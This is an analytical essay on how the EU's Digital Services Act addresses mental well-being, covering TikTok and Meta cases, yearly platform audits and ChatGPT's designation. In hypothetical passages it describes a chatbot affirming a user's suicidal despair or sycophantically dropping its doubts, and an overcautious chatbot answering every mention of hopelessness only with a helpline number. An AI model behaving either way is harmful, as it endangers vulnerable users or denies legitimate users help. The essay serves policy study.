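Charger safety is easy to test because the law sets requirements that a laboratory can check, and an unsafe charger is just as dangerous whoever buys it. A small sample can also be enough. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen chargers from Temu failed, the true failure rate would almost certainly be between 70% and 90%, and the testers would not need a comparison group to know that Temu had a serious problem.

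A decline in a user's mental health cannot be tested in a laboratory like a product bought online. A tester can pose as a suicidal user and record the chatbot's replies, which would reveal some dangerous answers but would not show whether real users become depressed or drift away from friends over months. Those users may also be losing jobs, changing medication or going through a divorce, and the same reply may comfort one person and harm another. The law sets no limit for loneliness as it does for chemicals in toys, and no agency checks users' mental health the way customs checks parcels. To separate the chatbot's effect from other causes, the Commission would need comparison groups, which existing research mostly lacks, and the company controls most of the data.

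The company also has a reason to avoid measuring its chatbot's harm carefully, because the results would give evidence to the Commission, and perhaps to the families suing it. Temu's fine creates some pressure to measure, since it shows that a company can also be fined heavily for not doing so. But a company could choose measures that are unlikely to embarrass it, such as counting helpline messages. The Commission could call such a measure inadequate, as it did with AliExpress's single figure. In that case, though, the Commission's own tests had found illegal products still on sale, and it has no equally simple test for what happens to a chatbot's users.

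## TikTok and Instagram: mental well-being as a systemic risk

Since 2024 the Commission has objected three times to how TikTok's design may affect users' well-being, and once to the design of Meta's Instagram and Facebook. TikTok conceded in the first dispute. In the other three, the Commission has reached only preliminary findings, and it has not yet fined either company over them.

### TikTok Lite

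In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. This version of its app gave users points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, which they could exchange for vouchers. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, according to Decision Marketing's *TikTok waves white flag over ‘addictive’ Lite Rewards*. The case ended on 5 August with binding commitments from TikTok to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme to get round the withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

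TikTok had skipped the assessment that the DSA requires before launching a high-impact feature, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024). The Commission could move quickly because it could point to the missing assessment and did not have to show that anyone had become addicted. The case did not settle what rewards TikTok could have offered if it had assessed them first.

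OpenAI could face the same complaint in 2027 if it gave ChatGPT a much longer memory, or a flirtatious persona, without first assessing the risks. But TikTok Lite's rewards were a separate programme that TikTok could drop without changing its main app. A chatbot often changes through an update to the underlying model, which may alter its manner in ways the company did not plan. OpenAI could call such an update routine, and the Commission would then have to show that a critical impact was likely.

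### Infinite scroll and autoplay

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named four features of the main TikTok app: infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos as the user moves down; autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap; push notifications; and a highly personalised recommender system. In the Commission's view, the constant supply of new videos rewards people for scrolling and puts them into "autopilot mode", which may weaken their self-control.

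The Commission found that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. It also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission thought TikTok should disable features like infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

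The Commission made nearly the same case against Instagram and Facebook on 10 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information it had about minors' use at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. Its time-management tools did not meaningfully reduce use, even though some were on by default for teenagers, and tips on a separate "safety centre" page did not seem to help enough. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system less focused on engagement. Meta has since entered what PPC Land (2026) calls a defence phase.

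For both companies, the Commission drew on their risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, along with published research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. Its announcements give no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how common compulsive use is or how badly the safeguards performed. The complaint about night-time use is still convincing. If a company knows how many 14-year-olds are scrolling at two in the morning and leaves this out of its risk assessment, it has not been diligent, regardless of why they are awake.

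That complaint would apply almost unchanged to a chatbot. OpenAI can see when, how long and how often people use ChatGPT. A sudden run of conversations at night might be a sign of dependence or mania, or the user might be studying for an exam, and the company would have to look into it.

### Rabbit holes in TikTok's feed

The finding of 6 November 2026 covers both what TikTok shows people and how long they watch. TikTok's For You feed is a continuous stream of recommended videos, and the more a user watches or likes one kind of video, the more of that kind it offers. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls the result a "rabbit hole". The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying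 mental health and body image risks* (2026) lists anxiety, lower self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders among the possible effects.

In its 2025 risk assessment, examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok discussed "Concentrated Content" and accepted that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. But TikTok grouped this risk with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rated the whole category "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them. The ratings therefore don't show how likely a rabbit hole is, or whether it is worse for a child than for an adult.

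TikTok also supported the lower rating with evidence that did not show whether its safeguards worked. The main one, which TikTok calls dispersion, spaces out similar videos that break no rule. But TikTok cited removals of videos that did break its rules, on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removal figures cannot show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also reported how many people used its controls, which does not show whether their feeds changed.

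To examine the repetition itself, the Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). Officials said they did not need the exact algorithm. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including ones on the theme "what I eat in a day", which may become harmful only after someone has watched hundreds of them. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. One reason, according to The Brussels Times, was that the system gave more weight to how long people watched than to their requests to see less.

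The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve its controls and test its algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). TikTok can still contest the findings, and it could be fined in 2027.

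The number of videos is less informative than it seems. At half a minute each, 20,000 videos amount to about 170 hours, which one keen user could watch in a few months. Nobody outside the case can tell how typical the results are without knowing how many accounts the investigators used and how those accounts behaved. Officials sensibly keep the methods secret so that platforms cannot game the tests, but this leaves TikTok, which may examine the Commission's evidence, as the main check on its quality.

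The tests also measure exposure rather than illness. They may show that dispersion fails to reduce repetition, but the Commission still needs clinicians and other research to connect repetition with harm. This approach is useful for chatbots because an investigator could measure how often a chatbot affirms a user's hopelessness late in a long conversation without first proving that it made anyone ill.

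TikTok may have better evidence of its own. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to Martin, an internal review found that he was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users could show what those changes achieved. The case also shows the moral problem with withholding safeguards for such a comparison. A chatbot company that gave a new safeguard to only some users at first would have to keep the delay short, leave people it knew to be at risk out of the comparison and stop once the results were clear.

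### What counts as mental harm

Neither the announcements nor the DSA defines mental well-being. The fullest attempt to define it comes from a lawyer and a psychologist, Pałka and Ilczuk (2026), in *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act*. They argue that Article 34 protects three "mental goods", each with its own threshold. The chatbot examples in the table are hypothetical.

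| What the law protects | When a provider must assess the risk | How a chatbot might threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's mental well-being | The consequences may be "serious" | A man abandons his friends for a companion chatbot |
| Public mental health | Any "actual or foreseeable" negative effect | A feature slightly raises the rate of depression among millions of users |
| The right to mental integrity | The service may alter someone's mental state without free and informed consent | A company secretly tunes its chatbot to make users feel guilty about leaving |

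Pałka and Ilczuk define well-being with a psychological model that has six parts: self-acceptance, good relations with others, autonomy, a sense of mastery over one's surroundings, purpose and personal growth. A person can therefore be harmed without having a diagnosable illness. Making some users sadder for a while would not be serious, since sadness is part of ordinary life. They admit that the DSA draws no line between serious and minor harm, and propose that the provider should have to argue that a harm is not serious. The DSA contains no such rule, but the proposal makes some sense because the provider holds most of the data.

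Public mental health is at issue when a service's design becomes a risk factor for disorders such as depression across the population, much as bad air is a risk factor for asthma. Pałka and Ilczuk would also treat harm to well-being as serious whenever it can lead to harm to public mental health. That test may be too broad, because among 45 million users almost any lasting unhappiness might push someone into illness, and the word "serious" would exclude very little. The Commission could therefore require evidence about disorders or suicide before relying on public health, instead of inferring them from slightly lower satisfaction with life. The tiny fall in well-being associated with continued use of Character.AI would be hard to judge even if the chatbot had caused it, because it could still matter across millions of people.

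Mental integrity is a right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Article 34 of the DSA covers it as part of its category on fundamental rights. For this right, whether people consented matters more than how they were affected. In a study published in 2014, researchers working with Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether their emotions would change. Facebook said its terms of service allowed this. Pałka and Ilczuk think the mere possibility of such an experiment without consent could breach the DSA today.

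But every conversation alters someone's mental state. Some scholars therefore require consent for technological means of altering it, such as a brain implant, but not for words. By that test, a chatbot could talk a user into despair without infringing mental integrity, since it acts only through words. Pałka and Ilczuk would still want companies to manage the risk of influencing moods in ways users don't expect. Courts have rarely applied the right to mental integrity directly, so the Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on well-being or public health.

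The Commission's findings so far suggest a fairly low threshold for harm to well-being. Social media addiction is not an officially recognised disorder, and the Commission refers to compulsive use and unhealthy habits without requiring a diagnosis. A court could interpret "serious" harm more strictly.

### From a feed to a conversation

A chatbot that keeps affirming a user's despair resembles a rabbit hole in that the user's behaviour sets the direction and each step looks like a reasonable response to the last. One reply agreeing that life sounds very hard would not be worrying, but two hundred such replies might be. An assessor who sampled single messages would miss this pattern, just as a moderator who checked single videos would miss a feed full of similar ones.

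But TikTok selects videos that other people made, while a chatbot writes its own replies, so the chatbot company is more directly responsible for the content. The replies are also more personal than videos in a feed, because a chatbot can discuss a user's own divorce and remember it the next week.

TikTok's safeguards would also work badly in a conversation. Dispersion might put a cooking video between two sad ones, but a chatbot that kept changing the subject when a user confided in it would be useless and probably cruel. It has to stay on the subject and respond better, perhaps by questioning a hopeless belief or asking who else the user could talk to. Such improvements are harder for an assessor to count than videos. Even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed about roughly one in four.

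One of the changes the Commission wants from TikTok is a feed that follows users' explicit preferences. This is probably an improvement, since people may linger on videos they would rather not see. The same change could make a chatbot worse by encouraging sycophancy, since a paranoid user might explicitly ask it to stop doubting him.

A chatbot also has no infinite scroll. It usually stops after each reply, which gives the user a natural point to leave. A company could make leaving harder by ending every reply with a question or sending a notification the next morning. Its incentive to do so would depend partly on how it makes money. Pałka and Ilczuk trace many of social media's harms to advertising, since people who stay longer see more advertisements. A chatbot company that earns its money from subscriptions gains less from an extra hour of conversation, which uses computing power it must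 pay for, though it still needs its customers to renew.

### The objection from delay

Critics can reasonably object that all this takes too long. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the proceedings that led to both the February and the November findings against TikTok opened on 19 February 2024.

| Case | Opened | Result so far | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 3½ months |
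| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary finding, 6 February 2026 | Almost 24 months |
| Instagram and Facebook, addictive design | 16 May 2024 | Preliminary finding, 10 July 2026 | Almost 26 months |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary finding, 6 November 2026 | 32½ months |

The Commission took nearly three years from opening the TikTok proceedings to reach its preliminary rabbit-hole finding, and by then it had still not required TikTok to change its feed. If it opened a case on ChatGPT in January 2027 and took as long, it would reach a preliminary finding in autumn 2029.

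Officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools, which they can presumably reuse, for instance in their ongoing inquiry into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. But tools for analysing video feeds would be less useful for chatbot conversations. The Commission can also order interim measures during a case, and the threat of suspension can work within days, as it did with TikTok Lite. However, it is easier to stop a new programme that nobody has assessed than to redesign a product that millions of people already use.

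Even a fine may not change the design. The maximum fine equals about 22 days' revenue. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hoped to take in as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, argues that technology companies have faced such penalties for a decade without fundamental change. He wants regulators to set measurable targets for safeguards and have independent monitors check the results. This approach would suit chatbots, because a target such as fewer replies that affirm hopelessness could still apply after a model is replaced. Delay is also a weaker objection to the yearly assessments and audits, which are due whether or not the Commission has opened a case.

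### The objection from free expression

American politicians have attacked the DSA as censorship. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, Vice President JD Vance warned Europe about digital censorship at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, and the US Congress has since spoken of a "Foreign Censorship Threat". This charge does not fit the rabbit-hole case very well, because officials want TikTok to change how it recommends videos and stressed to reporters that the case was not about removing content.

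A more careful version of the objection is that much of what makes people feel worse is lawful, and a company facing a large fine might play it safe by showing fewer videos about depression of any kind. People describing their own recovery would then lose some of their audience and have no official order to challenge.

How likely this is depends on the safeguard. If TikTok turned off infinite scroll or ignored viewing time, the change would apply to every subject equally, and nobody would have to decide which videos were sad. Dispersion requires software to sort videos by theme, and the software may put a support group in the same category as a video that makes an eating disorder look glamorous. The Commission's main demands are fairly neutral about subject matter, but its complaint that dispersion is too weak could push TikTok to sort videos more aggressively.

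Restricting a chatbot's replies may deprive the user of a conversation, though it doesn't take an audience away from any outside speaker. A company worried about a finding on mental well-being could train its chatbot to answer any mention of hopelessness with only a helpline number. The chatbot would then produce fewer dangerous replies, but it would fail a widow who wanted to talk about her grief or a student writing about suicide in a novel. Unlike limits on notifications, which apply regardless of subject, a safeguard against affirming despair requires the chatbot to judge what the user means. A sound risk assessment would therefore count needless refusals as well as dangerous replies, so that a company could not reduce one by quietly increasing the other.

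## The yearly audits of platforms since 2024

While the Commission spent nearly three years examining TikTok's feed, TikTok had to pay an outside firm every year to check whether it met the same duties. The Commission's delegated regulation on these audits gives auditors a special role in judging compliance "early on", so that their findings can inform regulators. Auditors have now reported on the largest platforms in three yearly rounds, though the latest is still incomplete.

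### How an audit runs

The company chooses and pays its auditor. Before signing a contract, it must check that the firm is independent and understands both algorithms and the risks the DSA lists. The firm that audits the company's accounts can qualify. Auditors may bring in specialists, so an accountancy firm could hire psychiatrists to help examine a chatbot.

The company then describes its internal controls, the processes and tests it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the benchmarks it uses to decide whether it complies. It must let the auditor use its test systems but may not influence the auditor's methods. The auditor must always test the controls, but has to test the algorithms themselves only if it has reasonable doubts or thinks such tests are necessary.

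The auditor gives a separate verdict on each obligation, with a "high but not absolute" level of assurance. The middle verdict, "positive with comments", means that the company complied but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or suggests improvements. A single negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor cannot force a change, because the company can reject recommendations.

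When the Commission adopted these rules in October 2023, it mentioned "chat functionalities" based on large language models in the recitals and advised auditors to combine several methods, especially where the company's controls are weak. ChatGPT's first audit period begins in January 2027, when its duties take effect, and the auditor will have a year to finish the report.

### Three rounds of opinions

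Nineteen services published audit reports in the first round, in late 2024. Three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Wikipedia was the only service that did not receive a negative conclusion.

The 2025 round covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating their compliance with so many of their duties.

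One lapse is enough to fail, so 19 failures out of 23 sounds worse than it is. Across individual obligations, negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These percentages seem to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so they may overstate the companies' compliance. KPMG also has an interest in the subject because it conducts DSA audits.

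Auditors were most willing to fail companies on duties that are easy to check. For example, 43% of services failed a rule on promptly telling people what the company had decided about content they reported. KPMG's 2025 figures for the duties closest to mental health look quite different:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
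| Reduce those risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Avoid manipulative design, Article 25(1) | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |

Each negative figure represents only one or two services. One platform, which KPMG does not name, failed on manipulative design. It used infinite scroll and time-limited offers. An auditor has therefore already faulted one of the features in the TikTok case, though for steering users' decisions and not for endangering their health.

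Some companies had not published their 2026 reports by 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). In one published report, the auditor FTI Consulting failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of everyone on its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning, disagreeing with its own client about what children need, but two failed audits have not changed Pornhub's policy.

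Google's latest risk assessments cover unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI by people thinking about suicide. Google's auditor will therefore probably have to judge an assessment of these harms before OpenAI's auditor does.

### Two auditors of X

FTI also audited X in the first round and was the only auditor to give any company a negative conclusion on Articles 34 and 35. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but never produced the document.

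X's policy is to leave more borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI also criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up could create a risk. A chatbot's memory would likewise need to be assessed as both a safeguard and a risk. It might help the chatbot recognise someone who had mentioned suicide a week earlier, but it could also carry a delusion into the next conversation.

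X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the law was uncertain and that the Commission, which was already investigating, might disagree with FTI. For the second audit, X hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The Commission had opened its case in December 2023, before either firm reported, so the investigation alone does not explain why only FTI reached a conclusion.

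Albert thinks X picked an auditor it could expect to stay silent. X's motive is hard to prove, and changing auditors can be healthy. Other EU audit rules require such changes so that auditors don't grow too close to their clients. Of the 19 services in both rounds, only X and AliExpress switched. But an auditor that wants to keep a client may soften its findings even if the client never threatens to leave. The delegated regulation requires a new auditor to take earlier audits into account when planning its work, but doesn't require it to follow up on each negative finding.

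### Duties under investigation

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to judge compliance with a duty that the Commission is already investigating. For this reason, auditors gave no verdict in the first round on the risk assessments and safeguards of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

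EY said in its Facebook audit that the Commission might have significant evidence that EY had not seen. Auditors may also fear being sued if they pass a company that the Commission then fines. The delegated regulation lets auditors withhold a conclusion when they cannot be confident enough in it.

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip checking a duty because it is under investigation. He notes that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. EY's argument would also excuse auditors from checking any duty, since a regulator might hold unseen evidence about it even before opening a case. Holznagel would treat an investigation as a reason for more testing. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the dispute as of December 2025.

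This practice could leave a serious gap in chatbot audits. If the Commission opened a case about how ChatGPT treats suicidal users, OpenAI's auditor might stop assessing the safeguards for those users until the case ended, possibly years later.

### Benchmarks that the company supplies

Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. It left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, Meta decided that handling a complaint "without undue delay" meant within 72 hours. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY gave its own interpretation of the DSA or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. An auditor who works this way checks whether the company meets its own standard.

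The delegated regulation is partly responsible, because it requires auditors to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this requirement can only cover ways of measuring compliance, and that auditors must still decide what the law demands. FTI made some of these decisions when it audited X. To judge whether X's terms of service were clear, it applied readability tests and stated the score it was looking for.

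Auditors may disagree about what a duty means when they interpret it for themselves. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on their duty to let people label posts as advertising. All eight passed, although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. Holznagel accepts that verdicts would vary more if auditors interpreted the law, as lower courts' rulings do, and regards this variation as a way of working out what the law requires. Publishing the companies' benchmarks also helps, because outsiders can now argue about whether a benchmark such as 72 hours is too long.

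For children, a better benchmark is emerging. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, including a recommendation that platforms not switch on AI chatbots automatically. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared themselves with the guidelines in 2026. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* suggests that auditors could use the guidelines to challenge companies, although they are not binding. However, the guidelines may not apply to ChatGPT, because they interpret Article 28, which covers online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

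They also do not set a standard for adults' mental well-being. OpenAI could therefore propose its own benchmark, such as a fall in the share of replies that break its guidelines. An auditor might confirm the figure without checking whether following them makes anyone safer.

### Checking process and checking outcomes

In the first round, auditors mostly checked whether companies had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a safeguard. EY inspected the scores YouTube gave the probability and severity of its risks, but apparently did not judge for itself how large the risks were. EY also declined to give an opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. Holznagel found similar disclaimers in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn.

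Auditors were just as cautious about the duty to assess major new features before launch. They advised AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search to write clearer policies on when such an assessment is needed, but did not name any feature that should have been assessed. An auditor could likewise approve OpenAI's launch policy without checking whether the last change to ChatGPT's memory needed an assessment.

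Albert attributes the caution partly to the duties being new and having no settled benchmarks. That was a reasonable excuse in the first year. Checking a company's process is also worthwhile, since a company that never looks for risks is unlikely to find them. But the delegated regulation also requires auditors to judge whether safeguards are effective, partly by comparing the risk before and after the company introduced them. They must also examine whether the company tested its assumptions with the people most affected.

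Holznagel concedes that most of the detailed rules concern how the company did its work, which encourages auditors to focus on paperwork. In the 2025 reports, KPMG still found gaps in how companies linked their safeguards to anything measurable. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified companies' transparency data. Data on users' mental health would be much harder to verify than these simple numbers.

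FTI's audit of X was tougher, but it also did not measure whether X's users were worse off. Most of its criticisms on risk were about missing analysis. A chatbot company with excellent records could pass this kind of audit while its users became more isolated, and a company with poor records could fail even if its users were doing well.

### Whether audits led to enforcement

In none of its main cases on risk assessment did the Commission first learn of the problem from a published audit. After the first round of audits, it fined AliExpress and reached preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over duties that their auditors had declined to judge. In July 2026, as Isola notes, it also issued preliminary findings against TikTok on protecting minors, a duty that KPMG had also declined to judge. Temu, which the Commission fined in May 2026, had published no audit report by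 December 2025.

FTI's audit of X comes closest to a useful warning, but the Commission was already investigating the same duties. In December 2025, the Commission fined X for transparency failures and left the risk duties under investigation.

The Commission had opened all these cases before the first reports appeared in late November 2024, so the auditors had little chance to find the problems first. The Commission may also have used the unredacted reports in ways outsiders cannot see. ChatGPT's first audit could be a better test of whether an auditor can find a problem early, if the Commission has not already opened a case.

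### A decision tree for effects on rights

Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, propose a more consistent way to judge risks to fundamental rights. Their free online tool guides the assessor through eight steps, from checking that the DSA applies to producing a report and a diagram. The assessor divides the service into parts, such as its recommender system and moderation, and lists the people each part affects.

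For each part and group, the assessor asks whether the service interferes with a right and, if so, whether the interference has a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect. The assessor then rates how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, including its effect on well-being. The tool records every answer, so an auditor can see where a company decided that a risk was minor.

The tool treats vulnerability as dependent on a person's situation, instead of assigning it to fixed groups. This would suit chatbots, since a healthy adult may become vulnerable after a bereavement or during a sleepless week.

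Sekwenz and colleagues developed the tool through three workshops, with 4, 11 and 20 participants. They also had a language model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, complete it in the roles of different institutions. In the scenario, people used AI to make sexualised images of others without their consent. The simulated company rated the harm to most rights lower than the other simulated institutions did. On consumer protection, the simulated auditor found no infringement, while the simulated campaign group found a serious one. The company also gave a high score for financial loss, possibly because it was counting its own losses.

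The researchers say these results are not evidence about real institutions, and a model told to play a company may simply act out a stereotype. Still, the exercise shows how people could follow the same steps and reach different answers. The tool would make such disagreements easier to find but would not settle them.

It also covers only the DSA's heading on fundamental rights, which includes children's rights and mental integrity, not the separate heading on well-being. The researchers prepared a second scenario, about children's compulsive use of TikTok, that comes close to covering well-being, but the well-being score is the assessor's own judgement. If OpenAI rated ChatGPT's effect on lonely users as minor, its auditor would still need evidence from those users to know whether the rating was right.

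## ChatGPT and Grok: which chatbots the law reaches

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but someone can confide in it for hours without it ever searching the web. OpenAI and its auditor have to decide whether the designation covers such conversations before they can judge the risk to lonely users. Other chatbots come under the same duties because their owners built them into social networks or search engines that the Commission had already designated.

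### From 11 million users to designation

OpenAI's half-yearly EU user numbers count only "ChatGPT search", meaning the product's online search features, which the company launched in October 2024.

| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
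| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the third from Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The fourth comes from the Commission's list of designated services, as reported in PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The last is from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

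In March 2025 ChatGPT search was just short of the threshold of 45 million users. OpenAI's next figure, published on 22 October 2025, was well over twice the threshold. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials were assessing it and would consider language models "case-by-case", GDN Online reported. In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that she aimed to finish the assessment in the first quarter, according to Stieffatre in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The Commission was still undecided in late April, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users, Brandstätter (2026) noted in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

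The designation came on 31 August, ten months after OpenAI reported passing the threshold. The European Commission gave the deadline for the new duties as "by January 2027", while some press reports, including PPC Land's, put it at the end of December.

The user count depends partly on how OpenAI designs the product. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT now searches the live web automatically when a question needs it. A person can therefore become a search user without meaning to. OpenAI could lower the count by making the model search less readily, but the count is more than four times the threshold, so it would have to fall by more than three-quarters to get below it.

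OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description of ChatGPT, according to Olaizola Rosenblat. OpenAI's help page gives the September 2026 figure and explains how to report illegal content, but it does not mention the designation or the duties that start in January. OpenAI could also accept the Commission's description and still dispute that the duties cover every conversation.

### Why a chatbot can be a search engine

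Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" by entering queries on any subject, and that returns results "in any format" in which related information can be found. This wording allows for a written answer as well as a list of links.

The European Commission found that ChatGPT meets the definition of a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". The Commission thus recognised that ChatGPT does more than search, but did not explain in its announcement what the classification means for ChatGPT's other functions.

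The search engine label fits ChatGPT fairly well when it searches the web. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) points out that ChatGPT draws on outside search providers, that people can make it their browser's default search engine, and that publishers can keep their pages out of its results with the same kinds of tags they use for Google. Those exclusions don't disqualify ChatGPT, since Google also indexes only a fraction of the web. Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act supports this view, describing a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into a single answer as a way of providing a search engine.

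Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) adds that when the Commission fined X under the DSA in December 2025, it had already taken a "functional approach" to deciding who counted as the provider, rather than relying on formal labels. But no court had yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when the article appeared, so a court could still reject the Commission's view of ChatGPT on appeal.

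The weakest point is the requirement that a search engine be an "intermediary service". The DSA recognises three kinds: services that only transmit information, services that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. The law professor Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press in October 2025 that designating ChatGPT would be "a bit surprising" because it did not seem to fit any of the three (*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*).

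Philipp Hacker and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2023, which Lorente and Gardhouse discuss. Users ask a language model for text, but the model produces it, so it is hard to say that the users provided it. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2011 judgment on eBay, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose its status as a neutral host by promoting its sellers' offers. A company whose model writes the text is even less neutral than such a marketplace.

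Lorente and Gardhouse answer that users do provide their prompts, and that they implicitly ask OpenAI to store them because they expect to be able to continue old conversations. This would make ChatGPT a host of users' prompts but not of its own replies. That may be enough to cover mental health harms, because Article 34 does not limit the risks a provider must assess to those arising from text that users supplied.

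The same difficulty applies to Google Search. Scholars disagree about which of the three kinds it belongs to, yet the Commission designated it in 2023. If a court held that a search engine must fit neatly into one of them, Google's designation could be in doubt as well. Il Sole 24 Ore raises the narrower question of whether generating content can be equated with what a search engine typically does. It notes that generative AI had a much smaller role when legislators defined search engines in 2022.

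The choice of label also affects OpenAI's liability. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have come with a safe harbour, a rule that protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about. But this rule covers information that users supply, so it probably wouldn't protect OpenAI from a claim over ChatGPT's own words, whichever label the Commission chose.

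### A night of conversation without a search

Suppose a man in Ghent has lost his job and talks to ChatGPT from 10 p.m. until 3 a.m. He doesn't ask for facts, and ChatGPT never searches the web. It consoles him at first, but eventually agrees that his family would be better off without him.

On the narrowest reading, the designation covers ChatGPT only when it searches, so OpenAI could leave this night out of its risk assessment. Stan describes the designation this way, as covering ChatGPT's retrieval but not its conversation. OpenAI's user count seems to follow the same division, so it would include the man only if he had also used search that month.

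The narrow reading produces odd results. If the man asked at one in the morning whether a crisis centre was open, and ChatGPT looked it up, that reply would be covered. Its next reply, which went back to discussing his family, might not be. The two would look the same to him, and the same model could have written both.

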